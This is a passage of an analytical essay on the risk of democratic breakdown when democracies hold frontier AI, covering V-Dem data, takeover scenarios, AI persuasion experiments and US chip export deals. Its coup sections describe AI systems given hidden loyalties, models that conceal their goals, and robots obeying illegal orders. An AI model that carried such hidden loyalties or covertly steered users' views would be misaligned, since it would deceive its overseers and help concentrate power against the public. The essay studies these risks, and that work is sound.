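Courts resisted more than Congress did. The administration attacked judges who ruled against it and disobeyed some court orders, but the score for judicial limits fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. Four federal judges ruled that Trump had violated the Constitution by punishing law firms that had represented his opponents.

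The US score for freedom of expression fell from 0.94 in 2023 to 0.73 in 2025, its lowest level since the Second World War. The White House began choosing which reporters could cover the president, and Trump sued The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal over their reporting.

V-Dem's experts reassess election scores only in election years, so the 2025 scores did not change and still describe the 2024 election, which was free and fair. By early 2026, however, the Justice Department had asked nearly every state for its voter lists and had sued the 24 that refused. Trump also tried to change voting rules by executive order, but courts blocked much of it.

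Trump's supporters argue that voters chose him to run the executive branch, so he may dismiss officials who stand in his way. The Supreme Court has accepted some of his claims to control spending, and members of Congress may support a president because they agree with him. These are fair points about some of the dismissals, but they don't justify punishing lawyers for their choice of clients. Even where the president acted legally, fewer people can now stop him from misusing a powerful technology.

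### Why V-Dem and Freedom House differ on the United States

V-Dem now classes the United States as an electoral democracy, no longer a liberal one, while Freedom House still rates it Free, with 81 points out of 100. These ratings are compatible, since electoral democracies also have free and fair elections. The two organizations disagree about how fast the country has declined. Its V-Dem score fell by 0.22 on a 0-to-1 scale in two years, while its Freedom House score fell by 12 points over two decades.

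Some of the difference comes from the methods. Even a complete collapse on one of Freedom House's 25 indicators would lower a country's score by only 4 points, whereas V-Dem gives much more weight to limits on the executive.

Freedom House's label is a good guide to whether Americans can vote, publish and protest. V-Dem's score is more useful for judging who could stop a president from misusing frontier AI, because courts and legislatures have to provide that check between elections.

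### How often decline begins and how it ends

The most useful historical figures come from *How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021), which identifies periods in which a democracy's Electoral Democracy Index fell by at least 0.01 in one year and at least 0.10 in total. The paper counts a breakdown if the country became a closed autocracy, held an election as an electoral autocracy, or remained an electoral autocracy for five years.

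Researchers found 96 declines in democracies between 1900 and 2019, 12 of which were still under way in 2019. Only 19 of the other 84, or 23 percent, stopped short of breakdown. Of the 96 declines, 59 began after 1992. Added up across countries, the years in which a democracy could have started to decline are similar in number before and after that date, so the yearly risk for each democracy rose by more than half.

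The V-Dem Institute's *U-turns – The Hope for Democratic Resilience* (2025) found that 41 of the 49 declines with a known outcome (84 percent) from 1994 to 2023 ended in breakdown.

The definition overstates how often decline ends in breakdown, because it leaves out declines that opponents stop before the index has fallen by 0.10. Weak democracies also have less room to fall. One that scores 0.58 can't lose 0.10 without dropping below the 0.5 needed to count as a democracy, whereas the United States fell from 0.84 to 0.74 in 2025 and is still well above that line. A stronger starting position doesn't guarantee survival, though. Hungary and Serbia were both liberal democracies when their declines began, and V-Dem classified both as autocracies within about eight years.

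Boese and colleagues also found that richer democracies were less likely to start declining, but wealth made no clear difference once a decline had begun. Strong courts and long experience of democracy went with a lower risk at both stages, while strong legislatures showed no clear benefit at either. These are correlations, and the researchers don't claim to have proved causation.

The United States has several of the advantages researchers have identified: it is rich, has a long democratic history, and still has fairly strong courts. But it also has a large population and a previous decline, both of which were associated with a higher risk of decline. The previous decline began in 2016 and stopped short of breakdown.

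### The risk over 20 years

These figures allow a rough estimate of how likely a democracy is to break down while it holds frontier AI:

Risk of breakdown = chance that a decline starts × chance that a decline ends in breakdown

The 96 declines began during 4,374 country-years (one country observed for one year) in which a democracy was not already declining, so the chance of a decline starting is about 2.2 percent a year. At that rate, the chance that a decline starts within 20 years is 1 − 0.978²⁰, or about 36 percent. Since 77 percent of finished declines ended in breakdown, the chance that a decline starts within 20 years and ends in breakdown is 0.36 × 0.77, or about 28 percent.

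That average includes many poor and young democracies. Western Europe and North America are a better comparison for the United States and its richest allies. V-Dem's publications describe at least five declines among the region's 22 countries since 1993: two in the United States and one each in Greece, the United Kingdom and Italy. That is a rate of about 0.7 percent per country per year.

| Group | Yearly chance that a decline starts | Chance that one starts within 20 years | Risk of breakdown |
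|---|---|---|---|
| All democracies, 1900–2019 | 2.2% | 36% | 28% |
| All democracies, 1993–2019 | About 2.7% | 42% | 33% |
| Western Europe and North America, 1993–2025 | About 0.7% | 13% | 10% |
| A democracy already in decline | Already started | Already started | 77% |

The 10 percent figure may be too high because it assumes that declines in Western countries end in breakdown as often as declines elsewhere. None of the five Western declines has ended in breakdown yet, although four are still under way. Five cases are also too few for a precise rate. The calculation treats every year as equally risky, and a decline that starts near the end of the 20 years might not lead to breakdown until later. Still, the result is plausible, because about one in eight of the countries Freedom House rated Free lost that rating over 20 years, and a country can lose it without a full breakdown.

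The risk depends heavily on the length of the period. Over three years, the same method gives a healthy Western democracy a risk of less than 2 percent. An advocate who expects a short critical period for AI could reasonably accept that risk.

The chance that at least one holder breaks down also rises with the number of holders. If five established democracies each had a 10 percent risk of breaking down within 20 years, and the risks were independent, there would be a 41 percent chance that at least one of them did. Sharing frontier AI among allies could make each of them less dominant, but it would also raise the chance that one of them became an autocracy.

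Once a democracy is in decline, the chance that the decline ends in breakdown has been about 77 percent on average. The United States is now in decline, but its high starting score, long democratic history and functioning courts are good reasons to put its risk well below that average. The 10 percent figure does not apply to the United States, because it describes countries whose decline has not begun.

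### Do democracies recover?

Many declines are later reversed. V-Dem calls an episode a U-turn if democratization follows within five years of the end of the decline. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea using data from 1900 onwards. Nord (2025) updates the count to 102 U-turns among 198 declines up to 2023, or 52 percent. In the published version of the study, the share is 73 percent for the last 30 years.

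These percentages cover every kind of regime, so they don't mean that 73 percent of declining democracies recover. An autocracy that becomes more repressive and then less so can count as a U-turn even if it never holds a fair election. Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, found that 36 of 68 U-turns between 1900 and 2022 started and ended without democracy. A more relevant figure, from the V-Dem Institute, is that since 1994 democracy has returned after 54 percent of breakdowns.

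Bianchi and colleagues doubt that these recoveries last. They found that before 1994, 82 percent of countries that went from democracy to autocracy and back kept their regained level of democracy for five years. Since then, only Mali and Malawi have, or about 10 percent, and both stopped being democracies in the sixth year. With so few cases the exact percentages mean little, but the difference between the two periods is large.

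Some recoveries fail because the old government's appointees and laws remain in place. Poland's Law and Justice party packed the country's constitutional court while in power, and after the party lost in 2023 the court obstructed the new government's reforms. The new government could either follow the rules and wait years for the judges to leave, or break the rules to remove them and weaken the rule of law again.

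The winners may also like the powers they inherit. Zambia's Hakainde Hichilema, whose predecessor had imprisoned him, won the presidency in 2021 on a promise to restore democracy. His government later stopped opposition parties from organising and passed an intrusive cybercrime law. V-Dem classified Zambia as an autocracy again in 2025. A new government that inherited frontier AI from an autocrat could face the same temptation.

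Even a lasting recovery may come too late to prevent misuse of AI. Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues found that in 39 of the 44 U-turns that began in democracies, democracy broke down before it returned. On average, the turnaround came about five years after the decline started. In most of these cases, an autocratic government would therefore control the technology for some time. It could copy model weights, build surveillance systems or attack its opponents before voters got another fair chance to remove it.

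### Are the warnings exaggerated?

The political scientist Daniel Treisman thinks many of the warnings go too far. In *How Great Is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023), he argued that the recent rate of breakdown is not unusual given countries' wealth and other characteristics. Breakdown is rare in rich, long-established democracies, and he estimated that the risk in the United States was extremely low. If the yearly chance of a decline starting in such a country were 0.3 percent, the 20-year risk of breakdown would be about 4.5 percent.

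Kaufman (2025) notes Treisman's finding that the share of countries that are democracies is close to its all-time high. V-Dem's latest figures, 49 percent in 2025 against a peak of 53 percent, fit this fairly well. Kaufman agrees that outright collapse is far from catastrophic worldwide, but argues that studies of collapse miss the many democracies that get worse without breaking down. Those cases also matter for AI, because a president who still faces elections but no longer has to answer to Congress could do a lot of harm before the next vote.

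Treisman also wrote before the American decline of 2025. His evidence is a good reason to expect rich, old democracies to stay healthy, but it is less reassuring about one that has already started to decline, because Boese and colleagues found no clear benefit from wealth at that stage.

Andrew Little and Anne Meng question the measurements of democratic decline. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), they looked at facts that leave less room for opinion, such as how often ruling parties lose elections and whether leaders evade term limits. They found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade, though they accepted that democracy had declined in some countries. They suggested that experts may have become gloomier as news about threats to democracy increased.

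Carl Henrik Knutsen, one of V-Dem's principal investigators, and his colleagues replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that simple facts don't capture the subtle ways leaders now tilt elections and pressure the media. They also found little evidence that experts had become harsher in their ratings.

Expert pessimism could still make the calculated risk too high. If half of the declines recorded since 1993 were false alarms, the 20-year risk for democracies in that period would fall from 33 percent to about 18 percent, other things being equal. Pessimism is a weaker objection to the American case, because nobody disputes that Trump fired inspectors general or that Congress passed few laws. But experts have to judge how much such events should lower a country's score, so the exact size of the drop to 0.57 is open to question.

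### The elections of 2026

In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). This is strong evidence that American voters can still defeat the president's party in a national election. From January 2027 Democrats will run the committees that can investigate the administration and demand documents, which could restore some of the oversight that collapsed in 2025.

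The midterm result also fits the pattern of earlier recoveries. The V-Dem Institute found that successful reversals usually come within one electoral cycle, or about four to six years. But it is too early to call the midterms a U-turn, because Trump remains president until January 2029 and can veto new laws. Democrats won back the House of Representatives in 2018, and his supporters still stormed the Capitol after he lost in 2020.

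Hungary's election of April 2026 was more surprising. Orbán had been in power for 16 years, and V-Dem had classified the country as an electoral autocracy since 2018, but he lost and conceded. Péter Magyar's Tisza party won more than two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to change the constitution.

The V-Dem Institute had warned that reversing a decline becomes nearly impossible after ten years. It knew of no democracy, except possibly Bolivia, that had regained its earlier level after so long. Hungary may become a clear exception. Orbán's defeat also gives some support to Little and Meng, since an autocracy whose ruler loses an election and leaves may not have been very firm. But Orbán had tilted elections so heavily in his favor that it took four to remove him.

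Magyar now has a large majority like the one Orbán used to weaken the courts and the press. He can use it to repair them quickly, but he will face few limits if he decides not to. Under Bianchi and colleagues' five-year test, nobody will know until 2031 whether Hungary's recovery has lasted.

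## Does advanced AI weaken the checks that set democracies apart?

Viktor Orbán left office in 2026 because he lost an election and Hungary's officials, police and soldiers accepted the result. A ruler who wants to stay in power after losing needs thousands of people to keep working for him and millions more to keep paying taxes, and they can refuse. Autocrats also need other people's cooperation, which is one of the few limits on their power. If AI could do the work of officials, police and soldiers, both elected leaders and autocrats would have less to fear from refusal, and democracies might lose part of what makes them safer.

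### Why rulers need supporters

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) offers a model that helps explain what advanced AI could change. In the model, every leader wants to stay in power, whatever the regime. The selectorate is the people who have a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the smallest group whose support keeps the leader in office. In a mass democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the voting rules decide how large the winning coalition must be. In an autocracy, the coalition is often a few powerful people.

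A leader can spend money on public goods, such as the rule of law, which benefit everyone. He can also spend it on private rewards for his supporters, such as government contracts and bribes. Suppose a ruler has 100 units of money. He can spend all of it on a public good worth 1 unit to each person in the country, or split it equally among W essential supporters:

Each supporter's private reward = 100 ÷ W

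Supporters prefer the public good only if W is greater than 100.

| Essential supporters (W) | Private reward for each | Value of the public good to each | What supporters prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | The public good |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | No preference |
| 20 | 5 | 1 | Private rewards |

If AI cut the number of essential supporters from 10,000 to 20, the ruler would do better by abandoning the public good. He might need to pay each supporter only 2 of the 100 units, which would leave them better off than the public good did, and he could keep the remaining 60.

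A smaller coalition also makes supporters more loyal. A challenger who wins may drop the people who helped him. In the model, a defector's chance of a place in the new coalition equals the coalition's size divided by the selectorate's. With a selectorate of a million, shrinking the coalition from 10,000 people to 20 would cut that chance from 1 in 100 to 1 in 50,000, and few supporters would risk switching sides at those odds.

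The model explains why democratic leaders provide more public goods without assuming that they are more civic-minded. *Applications*, an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on regime type and war, makes this point explicitly. Institutions give democratic leaders different incentives, and those incentives would change if the institutions stopped working.

AI could reduce the number of people a defeated president needs in order to ignore the vote, even though it doesn't change how many votes a candidate needs to win. But a fall to 20 is an extreme case. The model treats all supporters as equal, whereas real rulers depend much more on some people than on others. A ruler who relied on AI would also still need the engineers who maintain it.

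### Sudden coups

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of very advanced AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. The paper describes in detail how one person or a small group could seize power by using advanced AI in place of human supporters. It assumes AI that is better than top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, along with robots that can replace soldiers.

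One danger is AI that obeys a single leader. Forethought imagines an army that rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but don't specify which takes priority, so some robots carry out an illegal order. During South Korea's martial law in 2024, many soldiers held back, and obedient robots might not have done the same.

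AI could also serve someone in secret. The chief executive of an AI company might tell the AI systems that do its research to give the next generation a hidden loyalty to him. Each generation could pass that loyalty on, until an army bought a system that had it. Researchers have already built models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. In 2025 Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to give a prominent model a hidden loyalty unnoticed, because doing so took a lot of technical work. That protection will weaken if companies leave more of their research to AI.

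Exclusive access is dangerous even if nobody tampers with a model. If only a few executives or officials could use the best AI for hacking and weapons design, nobody else could match them. Companies and governments can have good reasons to restrict access, as with Mythos Preview and the recent cryptography research, but many such restrictions together could leave the strongest abilities with very few people.

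With these advantages, someone could take command of a badly designed robot army, activate its hidden loyalties, hack it, or secretly build a new one. The army wouldn't have to be fully automated. Forethought points out that a few battalions have been enough for some past coups, because they kept other forces from intervening.

No country has an army of robot soldiers yet, so a coup of this kind is not an immediate danger. Mature democracies have had very few coups, partly because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A government that replaced its soldiers with machines would lose that protection unless it trained the machines to refuse illegal orders.

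### Gradual takeover by an elected leader

Even without robots, an elected leader could use AI to escape limits on his power. Governments often have legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. Forethought argues that cheap AI labour would let a leader use these powers fully and apply them selectively. A tax agency that can normally audit only a small share of the population could audit every donor to an opposition party.

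A leader could also replace officials with AI, removing people who might delay an improper order, refuse it or tell a journalist about it. Forethought is especially worried about automation in bodies that are supposed to limit the executive, such as electoral commissions. The Trump administration fired inspectors general but still needed human officials to carry out its policies, and AI could reduce that need.

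In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state puts all frontier AI under a new agency and keeps the best systems for himself. These systems help his party win landslide elections and help him find legal grounds for prosecuting his opponents. He then uses the AI to attack the country's own infrastructure, blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers. By the time he dissolves the legislature, nobody is strong enough to stop him.

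Much of this scenario requires superhuman AI, but a gradual takeover could begin with far less capable systems. Existing models can read large numbers of messages and draft legal arguments. A gradual takeover would also be harder to resist than a coup, as other kinds of executive aggrandizement are. For established democracies in the next few years, an elected leader who replaces officials with AI is therefore a more serious risk than a general who uses robots to seize power.

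The leader's opponents would also have AI. If newspapers, courts and opposition parties could use equally good models, he would gain little from AI's strategic or legal advice. But they couldn't match his power to audit, arrest and dismiss people, and AI would make that power easier to use.

### Losing influence without a coup

Citizens could also lose influence even if nobody tries to take it away. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them. Citizens have influence through voting and, less obviously, because governments need them to pay taxes, staff the police and army, and write and apply the law.

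AI could weaken each kind of dependence. If AI produced most of a country's wealth, the government could raise most of its money by taxing AI companies and would have less reason to keep its people educated and productive. Machines could watch for unrest and put it down. AI might draft and interpret laws so complex that ordinary people couldn't follow them. Elections would continue, but politicians would rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and even what existing laws meant.

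Competition could push governments to reduce human involvement against their wishes. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that keep humans in charge of defence and economic policy to fall behind countries that don't. The race between democracies and autocracies could therefore pressure a democratic government to give up the human involvement that makes it safer.

*Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's article for the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes another version. In her invented example, AI companies pay most of America's federal taxes by 2032, and a council of officials and company executives controls the best AI. The president proposes to block a merger between two of the companies, but the council's economic models, which run on one company's systems, predict economic collapse. Citizens who ask their AI advisers hear persuasive arguments for the merger, because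 the same two companies make most of the advisers. Elections still take place, but the president's proposal fails.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar added that voters might accept such a system because it was making them rich. Candidates would compete to offer the best material benefits, while a few oligarchs decided foreign policy and investment.

Oil is the closest historical comparison, because it gives a government money without needing much work from its citizens. In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that governments with income from oil or foreign aid were more likely to respond to the threat of revolution by cutting back public goods, such as freedom of assembly, that could help their opponents organise. Under the same threat, governments that depended on their citizens' work were more likely to expand them.

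Other researchers doubt that oil harms democracy. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over many decades and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it still is.

Democracies have also survived becoming less dependent on their citizens in some ways. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and the men it no longer needed to draft kept the vote. Pensioners do little paid work and would struggle to mount a revolt, but many democracies treat them well because they vote in large numbers. These examples suggest that voting rights can outlast the conditions that helped create them. The comparisons are only partial, because other citizens were still working, paying taxes and serving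 in the army, and no democracy has ever operated when almost nobody's work was needed.

That situation is still far off. Income and payroll taxes on individuals, mostly on their wages, brought in more than four-fifths of US federal revenue in 2024. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people slowly lose influence. A public backlash, strict regulation or a chip shortage could interrupt that progress. 80,000 Hours also says power might stay distributed because progress may level off, governments may redistribute the gains, and people who want power may hesitate to rely on AI that could turn against them.

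### How persuasive is AI?

Voters could keep all their rights and still lose control if a government could use AI to change their minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how persuasive AI is, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with an AI model or a human who argued for the proposal, usually for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

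To give the humans a strong chance against the AI, the researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose the issues and spend about eight hours preparing. The best could win £1,000. Many returned for a second experiment after practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. The table shows how far each type of persuader moved people towards the proposal, relative to the comparison group.

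| Persuader | Average effect (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| AI models | 12.9 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Elite debaters before coaching | 8.3 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |

Speed seems to explain most of the AI's advantage. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a human, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate, and people mostly could not tell which ones were false.

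AI could also change what people did. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of the effect on opinions faded. After five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

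Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to covert propaganda. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used a normal chatbot, and the third used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The secret persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

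The two studies are fairly compatible. AI is very persuasive when someone discusses a policy with it, but a chatbot can't force its users to have that discussion. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) similarly found no evidence that AI was persuading people on a large scale in real life, although every campaign and intelligence agency could use it. Campaigns are only beginning to try, and CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported in October that some American campaigns were experimenting with AI text messages, mostly to hear from voters and sometimes to persuade them.

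People can also resist a chatbot's persuasion better if they know what it is for. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a notice that disclosed a chatbot's aim and showed people its exact instructions. The notice reduced persuasion by an estimated 2 points or more on each of the study's 60 British policy issues, while a simpler label had little effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that even a short general warning before the conversation helped.

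A democracy can require warnings like these, but a government that wanted to manipulate its citizens would leave them out. Such a government could also go further than the eight-week experiment, in which participants used one biased chatbot and could still get their news elsewhere. Nobody has tested what happens when every chatbot, newspaper and search engine favours the government for years. Hackenburg and colleagues add that persuasive AI could give power to the companies that build it, since they decide which positions their models will argue for.

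Little current evidence suggests that chatbots could secretly control elections in countries with a free press. The danger is greater where one government or a few companies control most of what people read.

### Can AI help people oversee the government?

AI could lower the cost of oversight as well as the cost of repression. For example, a model could help the FBI's short-staffed audit office by reading the record of every search for information about Americans and flagging suspicious ones for a person to review. Anthropic's automated search of its own transcripts suggests that checks on this scale are practical. Legislators could also use AI to find waste in thousands of contracts, and citizens could use it to challenge an official decision without paying a lawyer.

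These tools would be of little use to overseers who couldn't get the records, or whose models were much weaker than the government's. Forethought therefore recommends giving legislatures and auditors, as well as the executive, access to AI that is good at strategy. Overseers also have to want to use it, and better AI wouldn't have made the Republican majority in Congress question the president in 2025.

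Researchers have had some success using AI to help citizens agree. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model to mediate within small groups in Britain. Each person wrote an opinion on a political question. The model drafted a statement that the group might accept, then revised it in response to their criticisms. The experiments involved 5,734 people, who preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. Groups also tended to be less divided afterwards. The researchers got similar results in an online citizens' assembly that matched the make-up of the British population.

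Taiwan has used AI-assisted deliberation to help make law. In March 2024 its government invited about 450 citizens to discuss online advertisements in which scammers impersonated famous people. They met in small video groups, and AI helped run and summarise the discussions. Participants strongly supported requiring platforms to verify advertisers' identities, and parliament passed an anti-fraud law that July.

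Both trials are encouraging, but 56 percent is a small advantage over human mediators, and the organisers chose the questions. Taiwan's government was asking for help against scammers, so it had no reason to resist the answer. Governments would find it much easier to ignore an assembly that wanted to limit their power. AI mediation can help citizens work out what they want, but they still need elections and courts to make an unwilling government listen.

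Democratic institutions may also adapt to AI in ways nobody has planned, as they adapted to radio and television. The main problem is time, because AI could change a government in much less than the 15 years that democracies have typically taken to reform secret surveillance programmes.

### Does the starting regime matter more or less?

If AI made all rulers less dependent on other people, democracies and autocracies might become more alike. But the starting regime could matter more, because whoever was in power when the technology arrived would be harder to remove. The outcome depends on how AI affects the rates at which democracies break down and autocracies become democratic.

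The table below uses invented rates to compare a country that starts as a democracy with one that starts as an autocracy. The last two columns show the chance that each is a democracy 50 years later.

| Effect of AI | Democracies that break down each year | Autocracies that democratise each year | Starts as a democracy | Starts as an autocracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | 74% | 52% |
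| All change becomes ten times rarer | 0.1% | 0.2% | 95% | 9% |
| Autocracy becomes permanent and breakdown twice as common | 2% | 0% | 36% | 0% |
| Autocracy becomes permanent and breakdown ten times as common | 10% | 0% | Less than 1% | 0% |

Without AI, a country's starting regime matters less over time, because democracies can become autocracies and autocracies can become democracies. If AI makes every regime more stable, the starting regime almost entirely determines the later one. If AI makes autocracy permanent and democracy very fragile, the starting regime hardly matters, because nearly every country ends up as an autocracy.

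The case for a democratic lead depends on AI protecting democracies at least as well as it protects dictators. AI could help democracies by improving auditing and public deliberation. But loyal AI officials, selective law enforcement and exclusive access to the best models would mostly help whoever runs the executive branch, in a democracy as much as in an autocracy. AI therefore seems more likely to raise the risk of democratic breakdown somewhat than to reduce it greatly.

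Even if breakdown became twice as common, people would be much better off starting in a democracy. They would have a 36 percent chance of living in one after 50 years, compared with none if they started under an authoritarian government. That is a good reason to prefer a democratic holder of frontier AI, but it gives little reason to trust one indefinitely. The order in which a government automates its work also matters. A president who ignored an election result today would need thousands of soldiers and officials to obey him, but far fewer if AI had already taken over their jobs.

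## How should governments between democracy and autocracy be treated as AI partners?

The United States can influence how quickly other governments automate their work, because American companies design the best AI chips and train the best models. A rule of sharing these with democracies and denying them to autocracies would be clear for Norway and North Korea but not for the dozens of countries in between, and the United States doesn't follow such a rule.

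### Elections that are real but unfair

Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way described one kind of in-between regime in *The Rise of Competitive Authoritarianism* (2002). Under competitive authoritarianism, a real opposition runs for office and sometimes wins, but the government abuses courts, police and public money to tilt the contest. In Turkey, for example, the opposition won the largest cities in the 2024 local elections, and a year later the authorities jailed Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul and President Erdoğan's strongest rival.

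V-Dem classes Turkey, India and Singapore as electoral autocracies, though they have little else in common. Narendra Modi's party lost its majority in India's 2024 election and now needs coalition partners. Singapore's ruling party has governed since 1959, and Levitsky and Way thought its elections in the 1990s offered no meaningful contest. Yet Singapore scores slightly higher than the United States for limits on the executive. V-Dem also classes Russia and Iran as electoral autocracies, so a ban on partnering with all such governments would treat Singapore the same way as Russia.

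Other countries are hard to place because they are close to the line between democracy and autocracy. Nord and colleagues put 21 countries in this grey zone. Thirteen, including Kenya, Malaysia and Nigeria, count as democracies but might be autocracies. The other eight, including Indonesia and Mexico, count as autocracies but might be democracies.

A country's government can change before its democracy label does, as Hungary's did. In March 2025, Viktor Orbán's government banned the Budapest Pride march and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Huge crowds marched anyway that June, and the police chose not to fine them. Orbán lost power in April 2026, but V-Dem's current label for Hungary, electoral autocracy, describes 2025, so a rule based on that label would still exclude the new government. But a supplier that had ignored the label and sold Orbán better surveillance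 tools would have helped him identify the marchers.

A rule that excludes competitive authoritarian regimes from AI partnerships could exclude the United States, which supplies frontier AI. In *The Price of American Authoritarianism* (2025), Levitsky, Way and Daniel Ziblatt concluded that the United States had become such a regime, though V-Dem still counts it as a democracy.

### What American export rules reward

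In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies, all democracies, could buy advanced AI chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. Each country in the middle tier could import roughly 50,000 advanced chips by 2027, or more if its government or the buyers accepted security conditions. This tier included Switzerland and Poland as well as Saudi Arabia, so the tiers didn't closely follow regime type.

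The rule also created an export control on the weights of the most advanced closed models, as Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* explains. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally repealed most of the rule, including the control on weights, on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

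The November rule requires licences for chip sales to five more countries, because the government fears that buyers there will pass the chips on to China. American-owned buyers in those countries are exempt.

| Country | V-Dem class for 2025 | Licence needed for advanced AI chips, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Closed autocracy | Not for the government, two Emirati companies or eight American ones |
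| Saudi Arabia | Closed autocracy | Yes |
| Hungary, India, Turkey | Electoral autocracy | Generally not |
| Singapore, Thailand | Electoral autocracy | Yes, newly required |
| Indonesia | Electoral autocracy (+) | Yes, newly required |
| Malaysia | Electoral democracy (−) | Yes, newly required |
| Brazil | Electoral democracy (+) | Yes, newly required |

Brazil, which might qualify as a liberal democracy within V-Dem's margin of error, now faces stricter rules than the Emirati armed forces. That makes sense if the aim is to keep chips from China, since smugglers can operate in democracies too, but much less sense if the aim is to keep powerful AI from governments that would use it for repression.

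### The Gulf deals

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are autocracies, not in-between regimes. Both are monarchies in which no election decides who governs, and V-Dem puts them in the same class as China. The United States treats them as partners for reasons other than their type of government.

In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which would be the largest outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Its first part, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster that will cost $30 billion. The Emirati company G42 is building it with OpenAI, Oracle and other partners. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed controls G42. He is also the UAE's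 national security adviser and the president's brother, so the company is closely tied to the state. In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres.

The head of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund expected Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts by the third quarter of 2026, according to *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (Kamel, 2025). In September, The Straits Times said only that they were due some time in 2026. By then war had changed the plans. Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Officials now want to spread the rest of the campus across the country and put some of it underground. G42 says work is going as planned.

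In November 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, on the condition that both meet security and reporting requirements (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts of computing capacity and in September 2026 was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026).

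The UAE got much better terms in July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, buy advanced AI chips without a licence. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 can do the same, but only until 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or get a new approval. The stated reasons are the UAE's help against Iran, its investment of more than $1 trillion in the United States, and its controls on sensitive exports, none of which concerns how the UAE treats its own people.

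### Programmes for partners

OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025 to help governments build data centres and adopt its products. It presented the programme as a way to spread "democratic AI", which it said should prevent governments from using AI to amass control. The UAE was the first partner. In November 2026 OpenAI signed further agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and the use of AI in government, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026).

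In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to support exports of complete American AI packages, which combine chips, models, software and security. Groups of companies propose the packages, and the government can help with financing. The programme's main aim is to stop other countries from depending on Chinese AI, and buyers don't have to be democracies.

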